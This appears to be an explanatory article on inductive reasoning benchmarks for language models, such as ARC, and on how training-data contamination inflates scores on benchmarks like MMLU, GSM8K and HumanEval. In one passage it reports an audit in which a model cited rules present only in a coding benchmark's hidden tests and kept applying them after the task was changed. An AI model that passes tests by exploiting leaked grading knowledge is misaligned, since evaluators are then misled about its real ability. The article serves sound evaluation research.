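# Inductive reasoning tests for language models, and how memorisation distorts other benchmarks

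## Basic ideas of benchmarks, induction and recall

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble human exams, with questions about law or chemistry, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. Inductive benchmarks are more like the puzzles in an IQ test. Each task shows a few examples of a rule without stating it, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. The best known, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles on coloured grids. Some researchers regard such tasks as the best test of a model's general reasoning because they believe a model cannot answer them from memory. Ordinary exam questions, or close copies of them, often appear in the web text that companies use to train their models.

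A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, has 14,079 test questions, and people use the score mainly to judge how a model would do on other questions of the same sort. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that a high score means little unless there is reason to think it a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks, and that there rarely is. Even if that claim is too strong, a score can rise because a model has become better at the test without becoming better at that kind of task.

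### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. It works by taking a stretch of text and predicting what comes next. Developers train it rather than writing facts or rules into it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides this training into two main stages.

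In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nothing in the procedure favours understanding over memorisation. Training may instil a method of long division if the method helps to predict the text of school websites, but it may also instil the answer to an exam question if the two appear together on fifty websites.

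In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples of the work they want from it. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the output, so the reward can depend directly on whether the result is correct.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect of this training with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the training immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before answering "coffee bean".

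A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation in a single pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that this is too little for problems that require a search, where each step depends on the result of the last and the number of steps isn't known in advance. Writing out steps lets the model store partial results and continue for as long as the problem requires. There was evidence that this helps years before reasoning models existed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion weights on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a full solution, and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

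### Three questions about one rule

One simple rule for lists of numbers is to reverse the list and drop the largest item, which turns [3, 8, 5] into [5, 3]. An examiner could write very different questions about this rule.

| Kind of benchmark | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | In the programming language Python, which command reverses a list in place: flip, invert, reverse or mirror? | reverse |
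| Instruction | Reverse this list and drop its largest item: [2, 5, 4, 1] | [1, 4, 2] |
| Inductive | [3, 8, 5] → [5, 3]<br>[7, 1, 4, 2] → [2, 4, 1]<br>[6, 9, 2, 5] → [5, 2, 6]<br>[2, 5, 4, 1] → ? | [1, 4, 2] |

The Python question asks for a fact. You can guess the answer but not work it out, because Python's designers could just as well have chosen "flip". Knowledge benchmarks consist largely of questions like this. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Leading models now score above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the test to cover problem solving as well as knowledge, and one of their early observations suggests that the two should be distinguished. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, correctly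 completed a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

The instruction question supplies the rule and asks only for its application. This is deductive reasoning: working out what follows from a rule that someone has stated. Several of the most widely used benchmarks belong roughly here:

- GSM8K, the dataset that Cobbe and colleagues built, has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
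- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a demand for more than 400 words.
- *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 problems from 12 real Python software projects, and the model must edit the code to resolve each one.

The fit is loose because GSM8K and SWE-bench describe the task in words, but the solver must already know the arithmetic or programming. Still, none of the three benchmarks hides the nature of the task.

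Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular examples and applying it to a new case. In the table, the instruction question and the inductive question use the same list and have the same answer, and differ only in the information given to the solver. The benchmark paper *InductionBench* (2025) still described existing tests as overwhelmingly deductive.

Deduction, done properly, gives certainty, so anyone who accepts the rule in the instruction question must accept [1, 4, 2]. Inductive conclusions are only ever probable. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) treats this contrast as the fundamental difference between the two. In the list puzzle, for example, a solver might propose reversing the list and dropping every number above 6. This rule fits all three examples, but it turns [2, 5, 4, 1] into [1, 4, 5, 2], which the examiner will mark as wrong. Most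 people would prefer "drop the largest", presumably because the number 6 seems arbitrary, but the examples are consistent with both rules. An examiner who sets inductive questions must either rely on solvers to share a sense of which rule is the natural one or add examples that rule out the alternatives. Here, one more pair, [3, 1, 2] → [2, 1], would eliminate the rule about 6.

Psychologists have used puzzles of this kind to study how people learn rules. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested 389 people on 100 list rules, with up to eleven examples of each. Nearly everyone discovered "repeat every item twice" within three examples. About half never discovered a rule that outputs the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items. That rule is easy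 enough to follow once stated, so a rule can evidently be hard to find without being hard to use. Extra examples tend to help. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which uses 250 such tasks, both people and models generally become more accurate over ten examples.

The same split turned up when researchers gave one function to a language model in both forms. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, used functions such as *y* = 5*x* + 3. In the deductive version they stated the formula and asked for the output at a new *x*. In the inductive version they gave five input-output pairs, such as 5 and 28, and asked for the next output. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, was right about 30% of the time from the pairs and 96% of the time from the formula. Arithmetic, then, was not what held it back. (Liu and colleagues reserve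 a further word, abduction, for proposing an explicit hypothesis and checking it against the examples. Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line, and other papers on language models call the whole process induction.)

An inductive question therefore contains a deductive one. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) separates the two steps, inferring the rule and then applying it. A wrong answer does not show which step failed. Someone who answers [2, 4, 1] to the list puzzle has dropped the largest number but left the order alone. They may have missed the reversal, or noticed it but failed to apply it. *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) raises this as a problem for earlier studies, which had blamed models' failures on poor induction when poor execution could also explain them.

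### When recall and reasoning agree

Two students could each get 92% on an exam, one by working out the answers and the other by having seen the answer key. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use this comparison in *Benchmark Contamination* and point out that the scores don't show which student worked out the answers. The problem is worse for language models because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

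Contamination is the presence of test items, or of information about their answers, in a model's training data or in anything the model can look up during the test. A model takes a memorisation shortcut when it answers an item from what it stored in training, without the reasoning that the item's author meant it to require. Contamination makes the shortcut possible but does not show that a model took it, just as a student who has seen a question before may still work it out. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability.

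What counts as a shortcut thus depends on the purpose of the test. Nwadike and colleagues give an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A person who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it. A knowledge test should reward remembering the definition, but not remembering that the answer to this particular question is option A, though both earn the same mark.

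Recall is a more serious problem for reasoning tests, because it is not supposed to be enough to pass them. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person eats. A model can multiply 4 by 24, divide the resulting 96 by 16, and answer 6. But Cobbe and colleagues published the problem with its worked solution, so a model may also answer 6, and even reproduce the working, because that text was in its training data. Wherever the answer key is right, a model that repeats it gives the same answer as a model that reasons correctly, so a scoring rule that checks only the final number gives both full marks.

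There is a large grey area between these extremes. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model whose training data included three GSM8K-style problems and another whose data included 10,000. The first model may well need to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may need to do little more than fill in a familiar pattern to solve a 10,001st, even if that exact problem has never been published. Something similar happens to people. Fodor notes that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores on those parts but makes the test a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks.

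To separate recall from reasoning, a test needs questions on which the two give different answers, and these take care to write. O'Brien and colleagues altered the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication. Under that rule 3 + 4 is 12, and a model that uses ordinary arithmetic will answer 7. But 2 + 2 is 4 under either rule. The ordinary answer was still correct for about 20% of their altered questions, so a model could score about 20% using only ordinary arithmetic.

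Inductive tests are attractive because they seem to prevent memorisation from distorting scores. If an examiner invents a new rule for each item and keeps it private, the model should have no stored answer to recall.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human intelligence tests long before language models existed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell, drawing on ideas of Donald Hebb, divided adult ability into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that cannot be solved from existing knowledge, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person gains from education and experience. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reports that these definitions have changed little since. Cattell complained that existing tests relied too heavily on acquired skills and verbal ability. He built a "culture-free" test of seven non-verbal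 parts and gave the instructions through worked examples instead of words (Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*).

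## Why learning a rule from examples is proposed as a test of intelligence

Cattell wanted an intelligence test on which schooling would give people no advantage. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed something similar for machines. Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes the main theoretical case for inductive benchmarks, and it introduced the first ARC puzzles. Researchers at the time usually judged AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet's argument against doing so runs roughly as follows:

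1. A developer can raise a system's skill at a fixed task as far as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying training data.
2. Skill at a task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. A better definition of intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills.
3. To compare two systems, a tester must take account of how much each knew beforehand and how much practice each has had.
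4. A fair test should therefore use tasks that are new to the test taker, need only knowledge that every test taker has, and come with few examples.

Noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 legal positions, shows how a developer can give a program skill. A programmer could write out the best move for each position, and a program that followed the table would never lose. Someone who knew nothing about strategy could produce the same table by copying moves from a very large number of expert games. Either table would be useless on a four-by-four board. Most tasks involve far too many situations to list in this way, so "as far as they like" is an idealisation. But a benchmark is only a sample of a task, and a model that had stored the answer to every MMLU question would get full marks even if it could not answer a new one.

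Equating intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills is a proposal about what the word should mean, and people can reject it. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that so broad a notion reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) separates the two altogether. It considers a language model that reliably answers questions in some domain, with its weights fixed and all randomness removed from its output, and counts it as intelligent in that domain although it can no longer learn. Chollet, who regards intelligence as a process and skill as its output, would presumably reply that the intelligence lay in whatever produced the model. The example is also not clear-cut, because a model with fixed weights can still learn a rule from examples in its prompt.

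Some of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" means. However it is defined, a system's skill at tasks it was prepared for is little evidence of how it will cope with a new task that nobody prepared it for.

The tasks also have to be new to the system's developers. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, asks for systems that adapt to problems they have not seen and their creators did not anticipate. Otherwise a programmer who knew what kind of puzzle was coming could work out a method for solving it and write that method into the system, which could then solve puzzles it had never seen.

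### The formula and its problems

Chollet also stated the definition mathematically, using a measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a random string usually has none much shorter than itself. Without its subscripts, the formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of ( *ω* × *θ* × Σ ( *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) )

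| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *I* | The system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks |
| *ω* | The importance that the tester gives to a task |
| *θ* | The level of skill that the system has to reach on the task |
| Σ and *p* | A sum over the courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p* |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the task's shortest solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does best on the training examples |
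| *P* | Priors: the share of the solution that the system had at the start |
| *E* | Experience: the share of the solution that training supplied, not counting irrelevant information or anything the system already had |

In words, a system scores highly if it reaches a given skill by generalising a long way from little knowledge and little practice.

Suppose systems A and B both reach a skill of 0.9 on a single task, with a weight of 1 and only one course of training each. The shortest solution is 100 bits long, and each system starts with 20 of those bits, so *P* is 0.2 for both. A sees three examples, which supply another 10 bits. B sees three thousand, which supply 70. If *GD* is 0.5 for both, A scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.5, and B scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.5. Both would get the same mark on a conventional benchmark. The real gap would probably be wider, because three thousand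 examples leave less to generalise to. If *GD* for B were only 0.1, B's score would drop to 0.1.

Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every string. Gurevich points out that no program can even estimate that length to within a fixed margin. The lengths also depend on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes a length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists often treat as harmless, but that amount can greatly change the result when the formula divides one length by another. Gurevich imagines a task where *GD* is 1 bit over 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, *GD* for the same task is 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the choice of language alone moves the task from one end of the scale to the other.

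Gurevich doesn't think this invalidates the project, because Chollet's approach uses the mathematics more as inspiration than as a foundation. That seems right. The ARC benchmarks are designed to keep *P* and *E* small, and they score a system by the number of puzzles it solves, without calculating either quantity. The count is a reasonable stand-in for efficiency as long as the design works, but if a developer trains a system on many similar puzzles, *E* rises and no one can tell from the score.

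Another complaint, from *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), is that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. The formula doesn't strictly assume this, since it measures only what a system needed to reach the level *θ*. But the choice of *θ* can then decide the ranking. One system might need 5 examples to reach 50% accuracy and 1,000 to reach 90%, while another needs 50 and 100, so neither is more efficient at both levels.

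### Evidence from human intelligence tests

The formula doesn't single out puzzles about rules. A tester could instead measure how quickly people learn to juggle, since juggling is new to most people. The case for testing induction in particular comes largely from psychology, where the best-known test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, developed by John C. Raven in the 1930s. Each item in the advanced version is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing. The test taker has to work out the pattern and pick the figure that completes it.

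*An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta, 2025) describes five kinds of rule behind the items. A feature may stay constant along a row or increase in steps. The third figure may be the result of adding the first two together or subtracting one from the other. A row may contain three different values, such as a circle, a square and a triangle, or two values and a blank. Harder items combine several rules, and *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over the course of the test.

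Psychologists who study differences between people usually arrange mental abilities in three layers. General intelligence, at the top, affects performance on every mental task. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid and crystallised intelligence, and below those are narrower ones such as induction and deduction. The evidence for this arrangement is that people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) reports that John Carroll analysed 450 datasets of test results and found that inductive and deductive tasks were the best measures of fluid ability. In Carroll's inductive tasks, as in ARC puzzles, implicit rules govern the materials, and the subject has to discover the rules and show that they have done so.

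*Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which presents a newer matrix test, describes fluid reasoning as one of the best predictors of educational achievement, job performance, health and longevity.

Some evidence suggests that people learn while taking a matrix test, and that this learning is related to intelligence. Lozano and colleagues analysed the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 items. Stepwise rules became easier as the recruits met more of them, but several other rules became harder, perhaps because of fatigue or boredom. Recruits differed in how much practice helped them with addition and subtraction of figures, and differences in practice effects correlated with separate measures of ability. These results offer modest support for Chollet's definition, since most rules showed no improvement.

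It is less clear why matrices work so well. Solving one involves picking out the shapes, finding the rules, keeping them in mind and comparing the possible answers, and any of these could account for part of the correlation between matrix scores and other abilities. In Lozano and colleagues' account, working memory plays a large role in items with several rules. If much of the difficulty for people is holding several things in mind, matrices may be a rather different test for a model that can write down every intermediate step.

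### Core knowledge

Even a test without words requires some knowledge. To notice that a square grows along a row, you have to see it as the same object in each figure and understand bigger and smaller. Chollet's solution is to require only core knowledge, the ideas that humans acquire in early childhood, such as objects, counting, basic geometry and agents with goals. The list comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who proposed with Katherine Kinzler in 2007 that human thought rests partly on four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, with a possible fifth for social partners.

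Much of the evidence comes from measuring where babies look and for how long. As *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains, researchers show an infant the same scene until its attention wanes, then show a changed version. If the infant looks for longer again, it has presumably noticed the difference. Researchers can use this method to test whether infants expect solid objects not to pass through each other. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* describes how babies only a few hours old preferred to look at groups of objects whose number matched a sequence of sounds. Fish and insects can also recognise numbers of things, so schooling is unlikely to explain this ability.

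Psychologists still disagree about whether any of this knowledge is innate. *Is Empiricism Innate?* presents the rival view that infants acquire it through powerful learning mechanisms, sometimes soon after birth. A test designer doesn't need to settle the question, because the test only requires that people have the knowledge by the time they take it. In the formula, whatever a system knows at the start counts towards *P*, regardless of where it came from.

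A more serious objection is that these are human priors. A language model may have learned about objects from text and still be bad at seeing them in a grid, so it could fail because it lacks the permitted knowledge rather than the ability to reason. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault raise this objection to ARC in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, saying that the test depends heavily on human-like perception and so makes models look worse than they are. They add that some puzzles depend on conventions that people have to learn, such as reading a legend from left to right.

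Chollet accepts that the priors are human, and argues that researchers should measure "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" because no test can be neutral between all possible minds. *On the universal definition of intelligence* replies that this makes the definition more precise but also human-centred. That trade-off seems acceptable if the aim is to compare machines with people, as Chollet's is. It is harder to justify if someone takes a low score to show that a system lacks intelligence of any kind.

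### Why examples never settle the rule

Restricting the permitted knowledge also helps with a logical problem in every inductive test, which is that more than one rule always fits the examples. Suppose the examples are 2, 4, 6 and the question is what comes next. The obvious rule is 2*n*, where *n* is the position in the list, and it gives 8. But the rule 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) fits just as well for any number *k*, because the added part is zero at the first three positions. At the fourth it equals 6*k*, so the next number is 14 if *k* is 1, and a suitable *k* can make it any number. Extending the examples to 2, 4, 6, 8 rules out 14, but multiplying the added part by (*n* − 4) gives new rules that fit all four examples and disagree about the fifth number.

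The same trick works for lists, grids and anything else, because "do the obvious thing, except in the next case" is always a possible rule. An extra example can eliminate a particular alternative rule, as the extra pair did in the list puzzle about dropping the largest number, but it can't eliminate all of them. A solver has to prefer some rules to others before looking at the examples, and nearly everyone prefers simple ones.

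In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal version of this preference. His method considers every possible rule, written as a program, and discards those that do not reproduce the examples. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The method then scores each possible next item by adding up the weights of the programs that predict it. A long program can still have the most weight if the examples eliminate the shorter ones. Solomonoff proved that if some program generates the data, the expected errors of this method add up to a finite total, however long the sequence continues.

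No computer can carry out the full method, for the same reason that none can calculate Chollet's formula. The choice of language matters here too, because the odd rule would be the shorter one in a language with a built-in command for the sequence 2, 4, 6, 14. What counts as simple therefore depends on which ideas a solver treats as basic, so two solvers could each give the simplest answer and disagree.

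Core knowledge is supposed to provide a common language. The rule "move the blue square until it touches the wall" is short for a solver whose basic ideas include objects, directions and contact, but it might be long and arbitrary for one that treats the grid only as a string of digits. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault say that some ARC answers are ambiguous, and they wonder how far the benchmark tests problem solving and how far it tests whether the solver's intuitions resemble its designers'. Some dependence on intuitions is unavoidable. Designers can try their puzzles on people and drop the ones people disagree on, but this only replaces the designers' intuitions with those of people in general. When a model gives an unexpected answer, it's worth checking whether that answer fits the examples before concluding that the model cannot reason.

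### Induction among other abilities

Carroll's results favour deduction as well as induction, so they are a weak argument for testing induction alone. Other kinds of task also limit the use of memory. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair proofs in abstract logic. The symbols do not stand for anything, so knowledge of the world doesn't help, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that the tasks therefore draw on fluid intelligence. A computer can also check every step of a proof, so its validity doesn't depend on anyone's sense of simplicity.

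Broader accounts of intelligence give induction a small share. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 100-point scale for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Induction is worth 4 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, which also covers deduction and planning. General knowledge is worth another 10. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. This is a difficulty for a definition of intelligence based on acquiring skills, since a system can solve a puzzle from three examples and retain nothing for the next day. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats learning and reasoning as separate faculties among its ten.

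Defenders of inductive tests can answer that other benchmarks leave out induction. An inductive item requires the solver to find a rule as well as apply it, and models have often been much better at applying rules than at inferring them. Defenders can also argue that failing the test indicates a gap in a system's abilities, while accepting that a system that passes may have other gaps. This position is sensible, but it is weaker than claiming that inductive tasks are the best test of general reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied too closely to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles.

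### From people to machines

The claim that skill can come from preparation applies more strongly to machines than to people, because a language model can train on much of the internet, far more text than a student could read before an exam. The psychological evidence is harder to apply to machines because all of it is about people.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose the items in a test, and decide how to interpret its scores, by studying the answers of a particular population. In the usual model, a person's score on an item is a baseline, plus the person's level of the underlying trait multiplied by a "loading" (how strongly the item reflects the trait), plus noise.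 Scores from two groups are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that members of either group with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer. Researchers can check for this by estimating the baselines and loadings separately in each group. If these differ, equal scores may mean different things.

Such checks have often produced poor results for language models. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), questionnaires that measure several distinct traits in people often fail to do so in models, whose answers instead group by the direction in which the items are scored. This may reflect a poor method rather than the absence of the traits, and the paper recommends redesigning the questionnaires. These findings are only indirect evidence about puzzles, which have right answers,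 unlike the questionnaires.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault take nearly the opposite view. They argue that any test that measured intelligence accurately, directly, completely and exclusively in people would immediately work for models too. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on an IQ test from Mensa Norway, they considered the result absurd and blamed the test, which they think must be flawed for people too. Their principle may be true, but no existing test meets its conditions. Raven's matrices measure general intelligence only indirectly, through abilities that tend to go together in people but may not in a neural network trained on text. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues found that the abilities of the models they scored were very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for working memory. To find out whether inductive ability goes with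 other abilities in models, researchers have to give many models both inductive tasks and other kinds of work, and see whether the same models do well at both.

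## How models come to know benchmark answers in advance

Under Chollet's formula, a system scores lower the more experience it needed, but outsiders rarely know what experience a language model has had. A model can encounter a benchmark's content in pretraining, in post-training or during the test. It may encounter the exact questions, reworded versions of them, or just many questions of the same type. The effect on its benchmark score ranges from nothing to tens of percentage points. As *LeakScale* (2026) points out, finding an item in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. Measuring that requires comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the item. Companies rarely provide such a pair, so much of the best evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves, or from models with public training data.

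### Exact copies

Researchers usually publish a benchmark with its answers so that others can use it. Copies end up in code repositories and on web pages, and developers collect them along with other web text for training. Developers can search their training text for runs of words that also occur in a benchmark, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, but they have reached different conclusions about how much this overlap affects scores. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that OpenAI found very little effect on GPT-4's results, while Meta estimated that overlap might have added up to 14 percentage points to Llama 3's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

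Some recent models have memorised benchmarks almost in full. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have only been through pretraining. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered an MMLU question on abstract algebra and then wrote out the next three questions in the test, in order, with their options and correct answers. It also reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, including the reference solutions and a misspelling of "example". For GSM8K, it reproduced 80% of the test questions with their final answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

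Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The rescoring is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the recited items without having seen them. Its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, and its real ability at school arithmetic is presumably somewhere in between. But the method also misses anything a model has absorbed but doesn't recite.

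Copies can also enter in post-training, where they make up a much larger share of the data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each benchmark averaged 53.3%, and one trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore produced more than half the improvement that over a million clean ones did.

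The marking scheme of a coding benchmark can leak too. Many coding benchmarks grade a model's work with hidden tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Qin and colleagues describe an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. In 23% of its attempts, the model listed rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor never did. When Qin and colleagues repeated the exercise, one task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the model stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choirs, so the model may have learned them there. But the audit also found that the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain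 as ordinary knowledge.

### Forgetting

A model can also lose what it has stored. Bordt and colleagues showed this by planting test questions in the training text of small models. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training text, and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times each. The table gives the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly.

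| Weights in the model | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Both models had about 20 tokens of training text for each weight (a token is a word or part of a word), the ratio recommended in an influential study of a model called Chinchilla. Developers now train on far more text than that. Llama 3 70B had more than ten times as many tokens per weight.

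The advantage faded with more text. When Bordt and colleagues gave the smaller model 15 times the Chinchilla amount, questions it had seen 12 times brought no detectable benefit. In another run, they put all the planted questions into one early stretch of training. After five further Chinchilla amounts of new text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the advantage remained. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as copies of a popular benchmark from all over the web probably are.

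Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step *i* is *γᵢ* and the decay setting is *λ*, the shrinkage multiplies every weight by 1 − *γᵢλ*. The share of a change made at step *s* that directly survives to the final step *T* is therefore:

share = (1 − *γₛ₊₁λ*) × (1 − *γₛ₊₂λ*) × … × (1 − *γ_Tλ*)

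If *γ* is 0.0001 throughout and *λ* is 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99999. About 37% of a change then remains after 100,000 more steps, and less than 1% remains after 500,000.

The small model forgot faster than this calculation implied, so Bordt and colleagues use the calculation as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models that they could not afford to train. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B, an open model, the first 40%. The estimate is rough because early data also influences later training. It also does not imply that Llama has forgotten the other 90% of its data, and a model has little training left in which to forget items added during post-training.

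Bordt and colleagues tested this more directly on OLMo-7B. They showed a partly trained version four benchmarks, four times each, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with planted questions and also found a great deal of forgetting. However, questions seen 144 times still gave a statistically significant advantage after five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of further training. So did questions seen four times, but not those seen an intermediate number of times, a difference that looks more like chance than a real pattern.

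None of these experiments properly tested a single exposure. Bordt and colleagues tried it early on and found differences of one or two points, too small to measure reliably. A stray copy early in a long training run is therefore unlikely to matter much, but many copies, or copies that arrive late, can matter a great deal. ERNIE's recitations show that developers of current models can't rely on training to make a model forget the copies it saw.

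### Reworded copies

"Write a function that returns the largest number in a list" and "Given an array, find its maximum element" are the same exercise, but they share no run of words, so a filter that looks for matching words will remove one and keep the other. *LeakScale* lists paraphrases, translations and transformed examples among the things that exact matching misses. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), in a review of experiments with planted test data, notes that contamination crosses languages, so translated items can still do harm.

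In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) investigated how common "semantic duplicates" are in training data. These are items that mean the same as a test item, or nearly so, but are worded differently, and the paper calls their presence soft contamination. The researchers studied Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data, and searched 1% of its pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data.

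To search by meaning, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. For each problem in two coding benchmarks, they took the 100 most similar training texts and used a language model to identify duplicates. They also checked the ten closest matches for a set of logic puzzles and inspected the matches for a set of murder mysteries by hand.

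| Benchmark | Contents | Problems with a duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 simple Python exercises | 100%, all reworded |
| CodeForces | 468 competition programming problems | 77.5%, reworded or exact |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic grid puzzles | At least 49.5%, exact |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | None found |

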